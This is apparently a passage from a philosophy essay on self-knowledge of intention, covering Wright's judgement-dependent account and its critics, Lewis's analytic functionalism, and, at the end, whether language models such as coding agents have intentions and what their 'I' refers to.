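The conditions must also be independent of the facts being judged. Wright's example of a failure is the judgement that a remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive. A good judge of that must be morally suitable, and we can't say who is morally suitable without already having answered some moral questions. The conditions for intention seem more independent, because a person can have the concept of intention and attend to the question whatever he intends. Wright is not trying to define intention in other terms, so the word "intends" can appear on both sides of the equation.

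Finally, there must be no better explanation of why the equation passes the other three tests. Wright needs this condition to exclude pain. Someone who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is, and this too looks a priori, substantial and independent. But judging that she is in pain does not put her in pain. The better explanation is that pain has a distinctive feel, and feeling it is enough for her to know that she has it. Wright thinks this explanation isn't available for intention, because an intention, such as to resign on Friday, has no distinctive feel.

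The last test is the hardest to be sure of, because whether an explanation is the best depends on which others one has thought of. On Paul's account, consciously deciding to resign normally gives a man the intention and the knowledge that he has it. That would explain why his judgement and intention usually agree, even though the judgement doesn't fix the intention. Wright might reply that this explanation covers only intentions that begin with a conscious decision, and doesn't explain why people accept an avowal without first asking whether the speaker has decided anything.

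### Presuming that a speaker is not self-deceived

The condition that S must not be self-deceived causes trouble for the second test. Wright has in mind people who cannot become conscious of the intentions behind their conduct, and people who persuade themselves that they have formed an intention that would be desirable but hard to carry out, such as a man who resolves every spring to leave his job. Drugs could have a similar effect. Wright lets self-deception cover "any motivated condition which might lead to a subject's ignorance or error" about what they intend. But then a person who is not self-deceived is one whom nothing is causing to get it wrong, and the equation would be little more than the claim that people are right about their intentions except when they are wrong.

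Wright removes the condition that the speaker is not self-deceived, rather than replacing it with a list of the ways people deceive themselves, which nobody could complete. He holds that people are entitled to assume that a speaker is not self-deceived unless they have definite evidence that he is, and he calls this a positive presumption. If the colleague may presume that the man is not self-deceived, she may also believe what follows from it, that he intends to resign if and only if he judges that he does.

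Without the condition, the equation is false as a claim about everybody, since some people deceive themselves. But Wright thinks each instance is still *a priori credible*. For any particular person who has the concept and is paying attention, it is reasonable to believe, without investigating, that his intentions match his judgements about them.

Wright then argues from this presumption to his view of intention. Nobody waits for evidence before believing a stranger who says he intends to resign. Waiting would be sensible if intending to resign were quite separate from judging that one intends to. Wright explains our readiness to believe the stranger by proposing that, under our concept of intention, a person's own judgement settles what he intends by default, though evidence of self-deception can overturn it.

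To show that judgement fixes intention, Wright needs more than the fact that people trust avowals. People also trust a stranger who says that a train is cancelled, although the stranger's judgement doesn't make it so. If people trust avowals only because they trust testimony in general, or because human beings have a good record of knowing their own plans, then the presumption that avowals are true rests on experience and is no evidence that judgement fixes intention. It would also apply only to the kinds of speaker that people have experience of. Wright believes that the presumption is part of the concept of intention. If so, it should extend to any speaker who meets the C-conditions, though whether a language model could meet them is a separate question.

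The presumption can fail. In an example adapted from Hossein Khani, a woman tells a friend at lunch that she intends to go to the cinema that afternoon. She knows what an intention is, she is thinking about the question, and the friend has no reason to suspect self-deception. So the friend may conclude that she intends to go, and on Wright's view her own judgement makes this true.

The woman sets off towards the cinema but turns into a shopping mall. This isn't yet evidence that she was wrong at lunch, because she may have changed her mind. Then the friend learns that she was already carrying a ticket to the zoo for the same afternoon, thinks nobody should go to any cinema, and has been hoping for weeks that they would all close. A change of mind after lunch can't explain these facts, because they were already true before she spoke. They are a defeater, which means that the friend may no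 longer presume that she wasn't deceiving herself, and her judgement at lunch no longer settles what she intended then.

The friend could discover the mistake only because the woman had said what she intended. Someone who just watched her walk into the mall would have assumed she had been going there all along. The woman might never have discovered the mistake by herself. Hossein Khani imagines a self-deceived person living alone in an abandoned city. She has no reliable way to tell that anything is wrong, because whatever seems right to her will go on seeming right.

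Suppose the woman's claim had fitted everything else she said and did. According to Wright, when an avowal fits in this way, "there is nothing else that makes it true" that the person has the intention. It follows that people can't be wrong about their intentions in a way that could never show in their words or conduct. Someone who believes in Armstrong's scanner will disagree, since a scanner could malfunction without anyone noticing.

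Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, argues that Wright's defence proves too much, because it would make shape judgement-dependent as well. One difficulty with treating shape this way was that an object has to keep its shape while an observer walks round it. People normally presume that a pear does this unless they have evidence that it doesn't. If Wright may delete an awkward condition whenever people may presume that it holds, a defender of judgement-dependent shape could delete this one. To answer the objection, Wright would need to show that the presumption about pears comes from experience of pears, whereas the one about self-deception comes from the concept of intention. He relies on the same distinction when he argues that trust in avowals isn't just trust in testimony.

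Dorit Bar-On has a different complaint, that the conditions admit too many judgements. A man might notice how many job advertisements he has been reading and conclude that he must intend to leave his job. He has the concept of intention, he is attending to the question, and nobody has evidence that he is deceiving himself. But he has only inferred his intention from his behaviour, as a colleague might have done, so his conclusion shouldn't settle what he intends. In *Replies Part II*, Wright answers that he could restrict the account to the judgements that people express in avowals, though he admits that he has not found a way to identify these without bringing back the special access to one's own mind that he wanted to avoid.

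### An explanation that seems to go missing

Johnston has an argument against judgement-dependence that relies on a principle about explanation, not on self-deception. According to Johnston, if one thing is true because of a second, and the second is equivalent a priori to a third, then the first must also be true because of the third.

*Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* applies the principle to intention. It seems true that the man believes he intends to resign because he does intend to. On Wright's account, "he intends to resign" is equivalent a priori to something like "he is attentive, is not self-deceived, and believes that he intends to resign". If we substitute the second for the first, we get the claim that he believes he intends to resign because he is attentive, is not self-deceived, and believes that he intends to resign. That claim explains nothing, so either the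 equivalence is false or people are wrong to think that intentions explain beliefs about intentions.

Wright's equation doesn't quite supply the equivalence that Johnston needs. It holds only under the C-conditions, and once Wright deletes the condition about self-deception, it is merely credible a priori. This reply helps Wright little, because Johnston could restrict the argument to people who meet the conditions and ask why the explanation should disappear for them.

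The principle itself is open to doubt. Suppose an alarm rang because there was smoke. "There was smoke" is equivalent a priori to "there was smoke, and the alarm either rang or didn't ring". The longer sentence is a poor explanation of why the alarm rang, since it mentions the ringing, although perhaps the explanation is only clumsy and not false.

A defender of Wright could also deny that the intention causes the belief. We explain why a smell makes people sick by citing its chemicals, not a further fact that it is nauseating. Similarly, perhaps the man believes that he intends to resign because he has just decided to, not because the intention caused the belief. This explanation works well on Monday, when he makes the decision. On Wednesday it is more natural to say that he knows what he intends because he has intended it since Monday, so Johnston's objection still has some force in that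 case.

### A regress of judgements, and the interpreter

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, objects that the account is circular. Judgements can settle which hats are fashionable, because judgements and hats are different kinds of thing. But judging that one intends to resign is a state of mind with a content, just as intending to resign is. If judgements settle all facts about the contents of people's minds, a person's intention to resign would depend on their judgement that they have it, that judgement would depend on a further judgement that they are making it, and so on without end.

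Wright takes the regress seriously. He could stop it by saying that people's intentions depend on their judgements but their judgements do not depend on anything similar. In *Replies Part II* he calls this an unexplained exception. He would also still have to explain how people know what they judge, which is much like the question he started with.

The exemption may be less of a problem than Boghossian thinks. The course notes remark that he applies the point to every state of mind with a content but seems to have no argument for extending it beyond belief, though they add that it would be odd if belief were the only exception. Intention might differ from belief here, since a person can normally come to intend something just by making up his mind. The circle is also vicious only if Wright wanted to build mental content out of something that has none, and Hossein Khani, in *Intention and Judgment-Dependence*,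 stresses that the account is not reductive in this sense. The concept of intention appears on both sides of the equation, and Wright takes it for granted that people can make judgements. He can still say which facts about intention depend on which judgements, but he does not explain how states of mind come to be about anything at all.

Wright himself proposed a different solution. He borrowed from Davidson the idea that the facts about a person's mind are whatever an ideal interpreter would conclude from complete information about what the person says and does. He added that the interpreter must respect people's own accounts of their minds as far as possible, and ascribe to them as few unacknowledged states as possible. The man then has authority because any good interpretation has to give great weight to what he says he intends. There is no regress, because the interpreter works out the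 man's intentions, beliefs and judgements together.

In a footnote Wright asks whether this helps. What the man intends used to depend on his own judgements, and now it seems to depend on somebody else's.

Hossein Khani calls the result a third-personal account. Its equation would be that, under ideal conditions, S intends to do X if and only if an interpreter judges that S does. This loses the main attraction of Wright's original proposal, which was that the man knows what he intends because he only has to judge it. It is hard to see how he could know his intentions if they depend on an interpreter's judgement, since he has no special knowledge of what an interpreter would conclude. The ideal conditions are also difficult to state. An interpreter who already knew the man's intentions would trivially be right about them, so the interpreter's information has to be complete in some way that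 leaves them out.

Even Wright's original treatment of self-deception gives other people a role, because it requires that they could at least interpret the speaker and that his avowals make sense in the light of what he does. In 2007 Alexander Miller argued that this requirement undermines the account. If a speaker's avowals are credible only when they fit his conduct and make sense to others, then that fit explains why hearers may believe them, and the account fails Wright's fourth test. It may also fail the third, because the speaker's own judgement does not determine whether his conduct makes sense to other people.

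One can reply that Wright claimed only that judgement partly fixes intention. Similarly, a referee's decision can settle whether a goal counts even though the rules allow an official to overturn it in certain cases. This seems a fair answer to the objection that judgement plays no part in fixing intention, but anyone who gives it must accept that a person's conduct helps to determine what he intends, as well as helping others to find out.

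Hossein Khani's defence is more radical. He thinks that Wright never needed to worry about self-deception, and so never needed the interpreter. Wright's account assumes a rational agent who can make judgements, and someone self-deceived about nearly everything would not be one. If she is self-deceived only occasionally, an interpreter doesn't help. An interpreter she merely imagines will share her mistake. A real one would have to be present every time she formed an intention, but people can intend to drink a cup of coffee with nobody else there. He concludes that a theory of intention can ignore occasional self-deception, just as a theory of meaning doesn't have to rule out slips of the tongue.

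I don't think the comparison quite works.

Someone who says "Thursday" when she means Friday has judged correctly and misspoken. The woman at lunch said what she judged, but her judgement was wrong, which is the kind of failure that Wright's equation excludes. Hossein Khani answers that nobody can draw this distinction without assuming what each of them really intended. In practice, a simple way to draw it is to repeat the words back, because the first woman will correct herself and the second will say them again. Even if a philosopher may set occasional failures aside, the friend at lunch can't, because she needs to know whether this is one of them.

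*Intention and Judgment-Dependence* gives the interpreter a larger role. It argues that a first-personal account can't drop the notion of an interpreter altogether, because a speaker has to remain interpretable even though the speaker's own judgement determines what they intend. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Wright never needed such a requirement, but it is more plausible. If nobody could ever connect a man's avowals with anything he did, they would have no reason to take his words as statements of intention.

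### Commitments that people fail to live up to

On Wright's account, conduct can count against an avowal. Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, argues that an avowal can be true despite contrary conduct, because words like "belief" and "desire" each have two meanings. A desire to smoke may be an urge, which is a disposition (a tendency to act), or a view that one ought to smoke, which is a commitment. If a person never acts on a supposed disposition, even in the right circumstances, we have reason to doubt that he has it. But a commitment can survive any number of failures to act on it, as long as he is prepared to accept criticism for them and try to do better.

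Bilgrami's main example is a woman who believes that she believes her health is fine, though her friends can see that she is full of anxiety about it. Bilgrami thinks that she does believe she is healthy, in the sense that she is committed to it, and that she also has a contrary belief of which she is unaware. So on his account she is right about the belief she reports, whereas on the simple view she is wrong about what she believes.

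Bilgrami argues that, given how anxiously the woman behaves, showing her avowal to be sincere would require showing that she is ready, once she notices her behaviour, to accept criticism and try to live up to what she said. But having the commitment consists in this same readiness, so anything that showed her avowal to be sincere would also show it to be true.

This is too quick, because there are other signs of sincerity, such as writing the same thing in a private diary or having no motive to mislead anyone. Suppose a man who says he is committed to leaving his job passes every such test, but then shrugs when a colleague points out that he has done nothing about it. Bilgrami has to say that the man was never sincere. It seems more accurate to say that he believed what he said and was wrong.

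Bilgrami writes about beliefs and desires, but the distinction also applies to intention. Coliva, in *Wittgenstein self knowledge and nature*, combines a constitutive view of self-knowledge with the idea that people first acquire psychological concepts as ways of expressing their states of mind. Hossein Khani reports that, for Coliva, commitments, unlike dispositions, are judgement-dependent. On this view, self-deceived people have a commitment and a contrary disposition at once, and their avowal of the commitment is still correct.

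Hossein Khani objects that other people would have to judge whether a person's commitments and dispositions conflict, so the account would again depend on an interpreter. Coliva can reply that the avowal is true whether or not they conflict, so the account needs no condition ruling out conflict.

The main problem with treating intentions as commitments is that someone can truly report one without giving others any reason to expect him to act on it. A man who resolves every spring to resign may well have the commitment, since he accepts the criticism when his colleague teases him about last year, and promises to do better. On this view, she can believe that he intends to resign and still have no reason to expect him to be gone on Monday. Intentions as Bratman describes them stop people deliberating and guide what they do. A commitment that did neither would lack most of what makes it useful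 to know what somebody intends. Authority over commitments is safer than authority over intentions in Bratman's sense, mainly because a report of a commitment implies less about what the agent will do.

Bilgrami also defends a version of the other half of Wright's equation, on which people's intentions are not hidden from them. He argues that others can justifiably resent what someone does only if that person knows the states of mind behind it. Krista Lawlor objects in a review that when a self-deceived person harms someone out of spite, others blame that person for the spite as well as the harm. Bilgrami accepts that they do but thinks they are not justified.

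### Animals and small children

A cat crouching beside a hole in the skirting board seems to intend to catch a mouse, but it presumably has no concept of intention and makes no judgement about what it intends. The cat fails to meet the C-conditions, so the provisional equation implies nothing about its intentions and the case does not refute it. In *Replies Part II*, Wright lists "conceptually limited subjects" among those whose states of mind may go unacknowledged. Hossein Khani thinks it would be bizarre to apply the account to a parrot or a cat.

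If a cat intends to catch a mouse, something other than the cat's judgement makes this true. One could deny that cats have intentions in the same sense as people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this in passing when it limits the concept to humans. A follower of Bilgrami might add that the cat has dispositions but no commitments, since nobody expects it to accept criticism. This reply protects Wright's account, but it makes it harder to explain why a cat waiting for a mouse is like a man waiting for a bus.

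The alternative is to accept that the cat has an intention, and that facts about what it is doing and what it would do if the mouse appeared are enough to fix that intention. But then why shouldn't the same sort of facts be enough for people? Wright can answer that judgement fixes human intentions only in part, and that judgement matters most where conduct doesn't settle what someone intends. For example, the man's conduct up to Tuesday may not show whether he intends to resign this Friday or next, but he can still say which Friday he has in mind.

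Small children make it difficult to keep the two cases apart. A two-year-old who drags a chair across the kitchen to reach the biscuits intends to get them, long before she has the concept of intention. Later she learns to say "I'm going to get a biscuit", at first perhaps as a way of expressing the intention, as Coliva suggests, and eventually as a judgement about herself. It would be strange if the facts that made it true earlier that she intended to get a biscuit stopped mattering at that point, so they probably still matter, along with her judgement. How much the judgement adds depends on what those earlier facts were. Functionalists, whose view Richard Holton has compared with Wright's, think they were facts about what caused her state of mind and what it led her to do.

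## Functionalist accounts: intentions defined by their causal role

Functionalists define a mental state by what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Consider a two-year-old who drags a chair across the kitchen. She wants a biscuit, knows where the biscuits are, and will climb up and take one unless somebody stops her. For functionalists, facts of this kind are enough for her to intend to get a biscuit. Once she can answer the question "What are you doing?", her answers are another effect of the same state.

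A man's statement that he intends to resign can then have authority because an intention usually causes statements that describe it, even if judging that he has the intention doesn't give him it.

### Intention as a character in a story

David Lewis gave the view its best-known form, analytic functionalism, on which the causal role of a mental state is part of the meaning of its name. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, starts with a detective who reconstructs a murder for the guests in a country house. The detective says, among other things, that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, that Y went to the attic at 11:17 and set a time bomb, and that X later fired three shots through the French window. He never explains who X, Y and Z are, but the guests can follow him because they take the names to stand for whichever three people did all this. If they learn that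 only Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the story, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

Lewis thinks that words such as "pain" and "belief" work like "X" and "Y". The story that gives them their meaning consists of platitudes about what causes mental states and what those states lead people to do. Everyone knows these platitudes and knows that everyone else knows them. Lewis admits that nobody ever introduced the words by telling such a story, and claims only that they mean what they would have meant if somebody had.

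The full story about intention would be long. A short version might describe the intention to do something as a state that

- typically arises when the agent wants something and believes that acting in this way will bring it about;
- typically leads the agent to take steps towards the action;
- typically leads the agent to turn down plans that would prevent it;
- typically leads the agent to act when the time comes, unless something gets in the way;
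- typically leads the agent, when asked, to say that it so intends.

To turn platitudes like these into a definition, Lewis joins them into one long sentence, which we can write as T[intention, belief, desire], and replaces the names of the mental states with variables. The result, T[s₁, s₂, s₃], mentions stimuli, behaviour and three unspecified states. Putting "there are" in front of it gives what philosophers call a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey:

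∃s₁ ∃s₂ ∃s₃ T[s₁, s₂, s₃]

A functionalist account holds that some trio of states fills the causal roles it describes. If exactly one trio does, "intention" names its first member, "belief" its second and "desire" its third.

After the replacement, the last item on the list is that the state leads the agent, when asked, to say that it is in s₁. This isn't circular, because the definition picks out all three states at once, just as the guests can work out who X is from a story that keeps mentioning Y. The word "say" is a bigger problem, because saying something takes a mind, and a parrot can make the same sounds without saying anything. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, faces a similar problem with kicking a ball to a team-mate, and suggests describing the leg's movement by what it would do to a ball in ordinary conditions. A functionalist about intention could start with just the fact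 that the agent produces the words "I intend to resign" in reply to certain other words.

The definition leaves open what the states are made of. If physiologists found that a certain pattern of brain activity fills the role of intention in humans, it would follow that this pattern is the intention.

The story can also contain mistakes. X is still Plum even if Y went to the attic at 11:37 and not at the time the story gives. Lewis therefore requires only that mental states fit most of the platitudes. In his later paper, he says that a name refers to a state that fits well enough, even if imperfectly, and refers to nothing if no state comes close. The line between these two cases is vague.

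### How often reports have to be right

Suppose two brain states both lead people to plan their resignations and then resign, but only one also leads them to say, when asked, that they intend to resign. That state fits the causal role of an intention better, so it is the better candidate for what the word "intention" refers to. A functionalist can therefore argue that people's reports of their intentions are usually right, and that anyone who understands the word can know this a priori.

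However, the last item on the list, that people who intend to resign typically say so when asked, isn't enough to establish this, because it doesn't imply that people who say so typically intend to resign. Suppose someone asks a hundred office workers, ten of whom intend to resign. All ten say that they do, but so do thirty others who are merely fed up. The item holds without exception, yet three-quarters of the people who report the intention don't have it. To exclude this, the story must also include the platitude that people seldom sincerely say they intend something when they don't. Common sense probably does include it. Lewis gives a similar platitude about pain, that the belief that one is in pain never occurs without pain.

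Even with this addition, the a priori conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a state only has to fit most of the platitudes about intentions to count as one. We can imagine creatures in which one kind of state produces plans and actions, while an unrelated kind produces sentences that begin "I intend". The state that produces the actions fits nearly all the platitudes, so it may well count as an intention. If it does, most of what these creatures say about their intentions is false. We can know a priori only that if people have intentions at all, most of the platitudes about them are true. We seem to have learned from living with one another that the platitudes about reports are among the true ones.

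Lewis also describes how introspection could be infallible by definition, without committing himself to the idea. Suppose common-sense psychology includes the platitude that anyone who believes he is in pain is in pain, and that states which break this platitude even once don't fit common-sense psychology at all. Then nobody can believe he is in pain without being in pain. If the state that usually counts as the belief occurred without the state that usually counts as the pain, the person would have no mental states, and so no mistaken belief about pain, because nothing in him would fit common-sense psychology any longer.

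This is hard to accept for intention. Gazzaniga's split-brain patient was wrong about his own intention, and nobody concluded that he had no beliefs or desires.

### When words and conduct pull apart

Since a report is only one of an intention's effects, a functionalist can check it against the others. Suppose a woman has inherited her father's house and tells everyone who asks that she intends to sell it. Over the next year she cancels two appointments with an estate agent, replaces the roof, moves her books in and plants asparagus, which takes a couple of years to produce a crop. When her brother asks about the sale, she sincerely says that the house will go on the market soon.

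One state leads to her work on the roof and the asparagus. It arose because she loves the house, and it makes her avoid anything that might lead to losing it. A second state leads her to say she intends to sell. This may be a wish to please her brother, who would like his share of the money. The first state fits the role of intending to keep the house, except that it doesn't lead her to say so. The second does little that an intention to sell would do, apart from making her say she has one. She therefore intends to keep the house and is wrong about what she intends.

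Wright could agree, because her conduct is good evidence of self-deception. But suppose the house burns down the night after she first says she intends to sell it. Her statement then fits everything she ever says or does about the house, and according to Wright that fit is all that makes it true. A functionalist thinks there is a further fact about whether she was in the kind of state that leads people to sell houses. If she wasn't, she was wrong, even though nobody will ever find out by watching her.

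### Detecting an intention

If an intention is a state with a causal role, and one of its effects is the judgement that one has it, then people seem to detect their intentions much as Armstrong thought. Holton (1994) argues in *Intention detecting* that Wright's account is compatible with this.

Wright meant his account to replace the idea that people detect their intentions. Holton makes sense of the account by comparing it with analytic functionalism, then objects that Wright confuses the question of whether people detect their intentions with the question of whether they detect the concept of intention. Wright's account implies only that people don't detect the concept, so they may still detect their intentions.

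People's judgements about what they intend could help to settle which state "intention" refers to, even though each judgement comes from a mechanism that detects this state and sometimes goes wrong. Lewis's country house story can illustrate this. Suppose the detective explains the dog's silence in the night by saying that the dog knew X. The silence then helps to settle whom "X" refers to, because Plum would have fitted the story less well if the dog had barked at him. But the dog recognised Plum by smell, and might have failed to recognise him if it had had a cold.

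If so, a scanner in the brain is compatible with Wright's first test, which requires the match between intention and judgement to be knowable a priori. A state that the scanner never registered would be a worse candidate for being an intention, so we could expect some match before knowing anything about scanners. This also supplies a rival explanation to consider under Wright's last test, although it explains only a rough match. And it answers Johnston's complaint that Wright can't allow the man to believe that he intends to resign because he does intend to, since the man can believe it for that reason if he detects his intention.

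This account drops Wright's idea that the man's own judgement on Tuesday helps to make itself true. Everybody's judgements, taken together, help to settle the meaning of "intention", and one more from him makes almost no difference.

### When nobody could be wrong

Holton's *Bibliography*, an annotated list of his papers, summarises his 1992 argument that people can be wrong in applying a concept even if it depends on their responses. They are infallible only if the response is a judgement, the judgement is about that very concept, and those who make it are the same class of people who use the concept.

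A smell is nauseating if it makes people feel sick, but feeling sick isn't a judgement, and someone with a blocked nose can misjudge whether a smell is nauseating. Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, quotes two further examples from Holton's paper. One is the rough idea that a song is popular just when a majority judge that they like it. These people are judging whether they like the song, not whether it is popular, so everyone in a room could like it and believe that it was unpopular. The other is a game in which a team has whatever score the referee judges it to have. Spectators also use the concept of a score, and they can be wrong about the score even though the referee can't.

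Hindriks objects that the referee's call matters more than her judgement. If she takes a bribe and awards a goal she doesn't believe in, the score still changes. But a man who announces that he intends to resign, when he only wants a raise, doesn't acquire the intention by announcing it. So even if his judgement fixes what he intends, a colleague has to rely on his sincerity to learn what he has judged.

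On Wright's account, the response is a judgement about intention, and each person's judgement has authority only over his own intentions. The colleague uses the same concept but can easily be wrong when she applies it to the man. For a functionalist, the man can also be wrong about his own intentions, because judgements are only part of what fixes the concept.

### Could a rational agent be blind to its own intentions?

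Sydney Shoemaker, also a functionalist, thought that comparing self-knowledge to detection made a mental state and the knowledge of it too independent of each other. In lectures published in 1994, he discussed a *self-blind* person, who reasons as well as anyone and has the concepts of belief, desire and intention, but can find out about his own attitudes only as an observer would. Shoemaker argued that no such person could exist.

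Shoemaker's best-known argument concerns belief. Even a supposedly self-blind man, if he is rational, will see that it would be absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." He will also see that if he takes it to be raining, he should say yes when asked whether he believes it is. He will therefore answer questions about his beliefs just as other people do. Shoemaker saw no reason to suppose that the blindness exists if nothing the man says or does ever reveals it. On Shoemaker's view, a rational person who has the concept of belief and believes that it is raining needs no further mechanism to be aware of believing it.

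One could try a similar argument for intention. The man who has decided to resign must find a way to do it and drop conflicting plans, which seems to require knowing that he intends to resign. Byrne remarks that no patients seem to have lost only the ability to know what they want, which also fits Shoemaker's view.

But an intention can guide planning whether or not the agent also has a belief about it. The man can reason from "I'm resigning on Friday" to "so I can't run Monday's meeting" without thinking about his intentions, and the two-year-old fetches the chair before she has the concept of an intention. Shoemaker's argument about belief is open to a related doubt. If a clever man could learn to answer questions about his beliefs by considering the weather, he may have found a method of knowing what he believes, but it doesn't follow that he would have known without a method.

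Shoemaker's conclusion also applies to people only so far as they are rational. The woman with the asparagus isn't being very rational about the house, so the argument gives her brother little reason to believe her.

### Exceptional people and other kinds of creature

*Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward 2004) sets out two cases from Lewis's 1980 paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain". A madman feels pain, but his pain has quite different causes and effects from other people's. A Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but the state that fills this causal role is the inflation of cavities in his feet, whereas in humans it is something like the activity of certain nerve fibres. The madman isn't in pain if pain is whatever state fills the role in the individual, and the Martian isn't if pain is the human bodily state.

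Lewis's solution is that a state fills a role relative to a population. A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects in the pain role when members of that population are in it. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the population appropriate to him. Lewis's *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) also includes in the pain role causing the judgement that one is in pain.

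Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extends the idea to beliefs and desires by comparing people to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this type. Suppose one 58C is defective, so that the state works differently in it. Someone who examined only this machine would have no reason to connect the state with that number. Lewis thinks the machine still has the number in register 17 when it is in that state, because it is a 58C.

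Intention can work the same way. After a stroke, a woman may intend to visit her son and be unable to say so. Her state is still that intention because it leads most people who have it to say so. This requires Elliott's distinction, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, between a state that *occupies* a role for a population and one that *verifies* the role in an individual, which it does only to the extent that it has the right causes and effects in that individual.

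On Lewis's account, whether the woman intends to sell her father's house could depend on the population. Suppose the state behind her words is the one that leads most people to sell their houses, but it has odd effects in her. Lewis would then have to say that she does intend to sell, so her report would be true even though her brother still wouldn't get his money.

On this version of functionalism, the claim that people's reports of their intentions are usually right is a generalisation about a population. It supports believing a stranger's report of what he intends, provided he belongs to that population and nothing suggests he is an exception.

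Lewis concedes that it seems odd for one person's state of mind to depend on how causes work in other people. If everyone else's brain changed overnight, so that the state the man is now in led other people to stay in their jobs, he might no longer intend to resign, even though nothing in him had changed. Lewis regards the theory as a compromise because it has to allow for exceptions, and whether someone is an exception depends on what other people are like.

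The man can know what he intends without first studying other people, just as he can recognise water without knowing chemistry. If he is an ordinary human being, the state that counts as his intention normally causes his judgement that he has it. Functionalism therefore avoids the difficulty with letting an interpreter decide what he intends, which was that he would have to study other people to find out.

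Elliott raises a different problem, based on the size of the population. If a resident of Los Angeles swapped places with a New Yorker two feet taller or shorter, the average height in Los Angeles would change by about 150 nanometres. What is typical of all human beings depends just as little on any one of them. Suppose we define a contrived state that one man is in when he is in the brain state that normally leads to staying in a job. Everybody else is in the contrived state when they are in the brain state that normally leads to resigning. With at most one exception among billions of people, the contrived state does what an intention to resign should do. It therefore seems to fit the role about as well as the real intention, and by that standard the man intends to resign when he is in the brain state that leads people to stay. Elliott argues that, if nothing excludes such contrived states,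 anyone could count as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires.

He doesn't think this is a reason to give up functionalism. One repair he considers would give some weight to how natural a state is, which would rule out a state patched together from different states in different people. That seems reasonable, since physiologists looking for the state behind people's resignations would never have proposed such a patchwork.

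Identifying the appropriate population is harder. Lewis gives four criteria that count in a population's favour: it is the human one, the individual belongs to it, the individual is unexceptional in it, and it is a natural kind, such as a species. Alward applies them to a mad Martian, whose foot cavities inflate for the wrong reasons and with the wrong effects. Humans meet the first and last criteria. Martians also meet two, because the mad Martian is one of them and they are a natural kind. So do mad Martians, because he belongs to that group and is unexceptional in it. The criteria therefore produce a tie, although Lewis wanted to say that the mad Martian is in pain.

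Giving the criteria different weights doesn't remove the difficulty. We want to compare the human madman with other humans, not with a broader biological group in which his reactions would be normal, so being human must count for more than being unexceptional. But we also want to compare an artificially intelligent robot with robots of similar design, which are not a natural kind, and that requires the opposite weighting.

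Alward concludes that the theory may be beyond saving. That would follow if a fixed scoring rule had to decide every case, but Lewis never expected one to. He accepts that it can be unclear which of several kinds is an individual's own, and that the individual's attitudes are indeterminate when those kinds imply different ones. This seldom matters for humans, who nearly always belong to one obvious kind, but a language model might belong to several.

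## Whether a language model has intentions, and who its "I" refers to

When an agent writes "I intend to leave the tests unmodified", the sentence is true only if something has that intention and "I" refers to that thing. People seldom question either condition when a colleague says he is resigning, because he clearly has intentions and "I" can only refer to him. Both conditions are disputed for language models. Someone could even accept that a model's conduct shows intentions but deny that "I" in its sentences refers to whatever has them.

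### From answering questions to having intentions

Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) makes the boldest case that language models have intentions. They start from the claim that anyone can observe ChatGPT understanding and answering a question, such as what the capital of France is. They then argue that answering a question is a speech act, that a speech act is an action, and that anything that acts has intentions, which set the action's goal and shape how it goes. They conclude that ChatGPT has intentions and, by similar steps, that it has knowledge, beliefs and the ability to reason.

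They argue that anyone who sees an action may reasonably conclude that there is an intention behind it, and should need strong evidence to give that conclusion up, though they don't claim that these links hold by definition. They don't accept the objection that a model is "just" autocomplete as such evidence, and compare it to saying that a van Gogh is just pigment in oil. They also don't count the models' bizarre mistakes as strong evidence, since children make bizarre mistakes too and still have plans.

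A sceptic will reject the first step, saying that ChatGPT produces the word "Paris" without answering anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the opposite direction. They hold that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. On their view, the agent's sentence about the tests is neither true nor false, which is hard to accept when a programmer can read it and check it against the file.

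Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that the agent performs a speech act when it writes that sentence, their argument shows only that it intends to say it will leave the tests alone. The person in charge wants to know whether it intends to leave them alone. A man who is bluffing to get a raise also intends to say that he is going to resign, without intending to do it. Cappelen and Dever also don't fully explain the intention to speak. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) makes the related complaint that they leave unexplored what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be.

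### Intentions as the best explanation of conduct

Perhaps a model's words could have meaning even if the model has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even new text can inherit its meaning from the human writing behind it. They also see a difficulty, which is that models can make up names for things, including things they have just created, such as part of a picture built from keyboard characters. No human has used that name for that thing, so the model has nobody to inherit the reference from.

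*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes interpretationism, the view that a system has intentions if ascribing them is the best way to explain what it does, whatever goes on inside it.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply the same test to coding agents. A coding agent divides a task into parts, writes code in several files, runs the tests and tries something else when they fail. Often it writes out a list of steps and follows it. The natural explanation is that the agent believes, for example, that a certain function is broken, wants to give the user a working program and intends to rewrite the function.

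Goldstein and Levinstein still think the question is open. They worry, among other things, that the user's prompt sets the agent's goals. This objection seems weak, because an employee who repairs a program on his manager's orders still intends to repair it. Patrick Butlin gives more weight to where goals come from. According to Millière and Buckner, he counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for what they help to achieve later, but says it has desires only if it has also learned an integrated set of goals. Most language-model agents arguably meet only the first condition, in which case they might intend things without having desires in this fuller sense.

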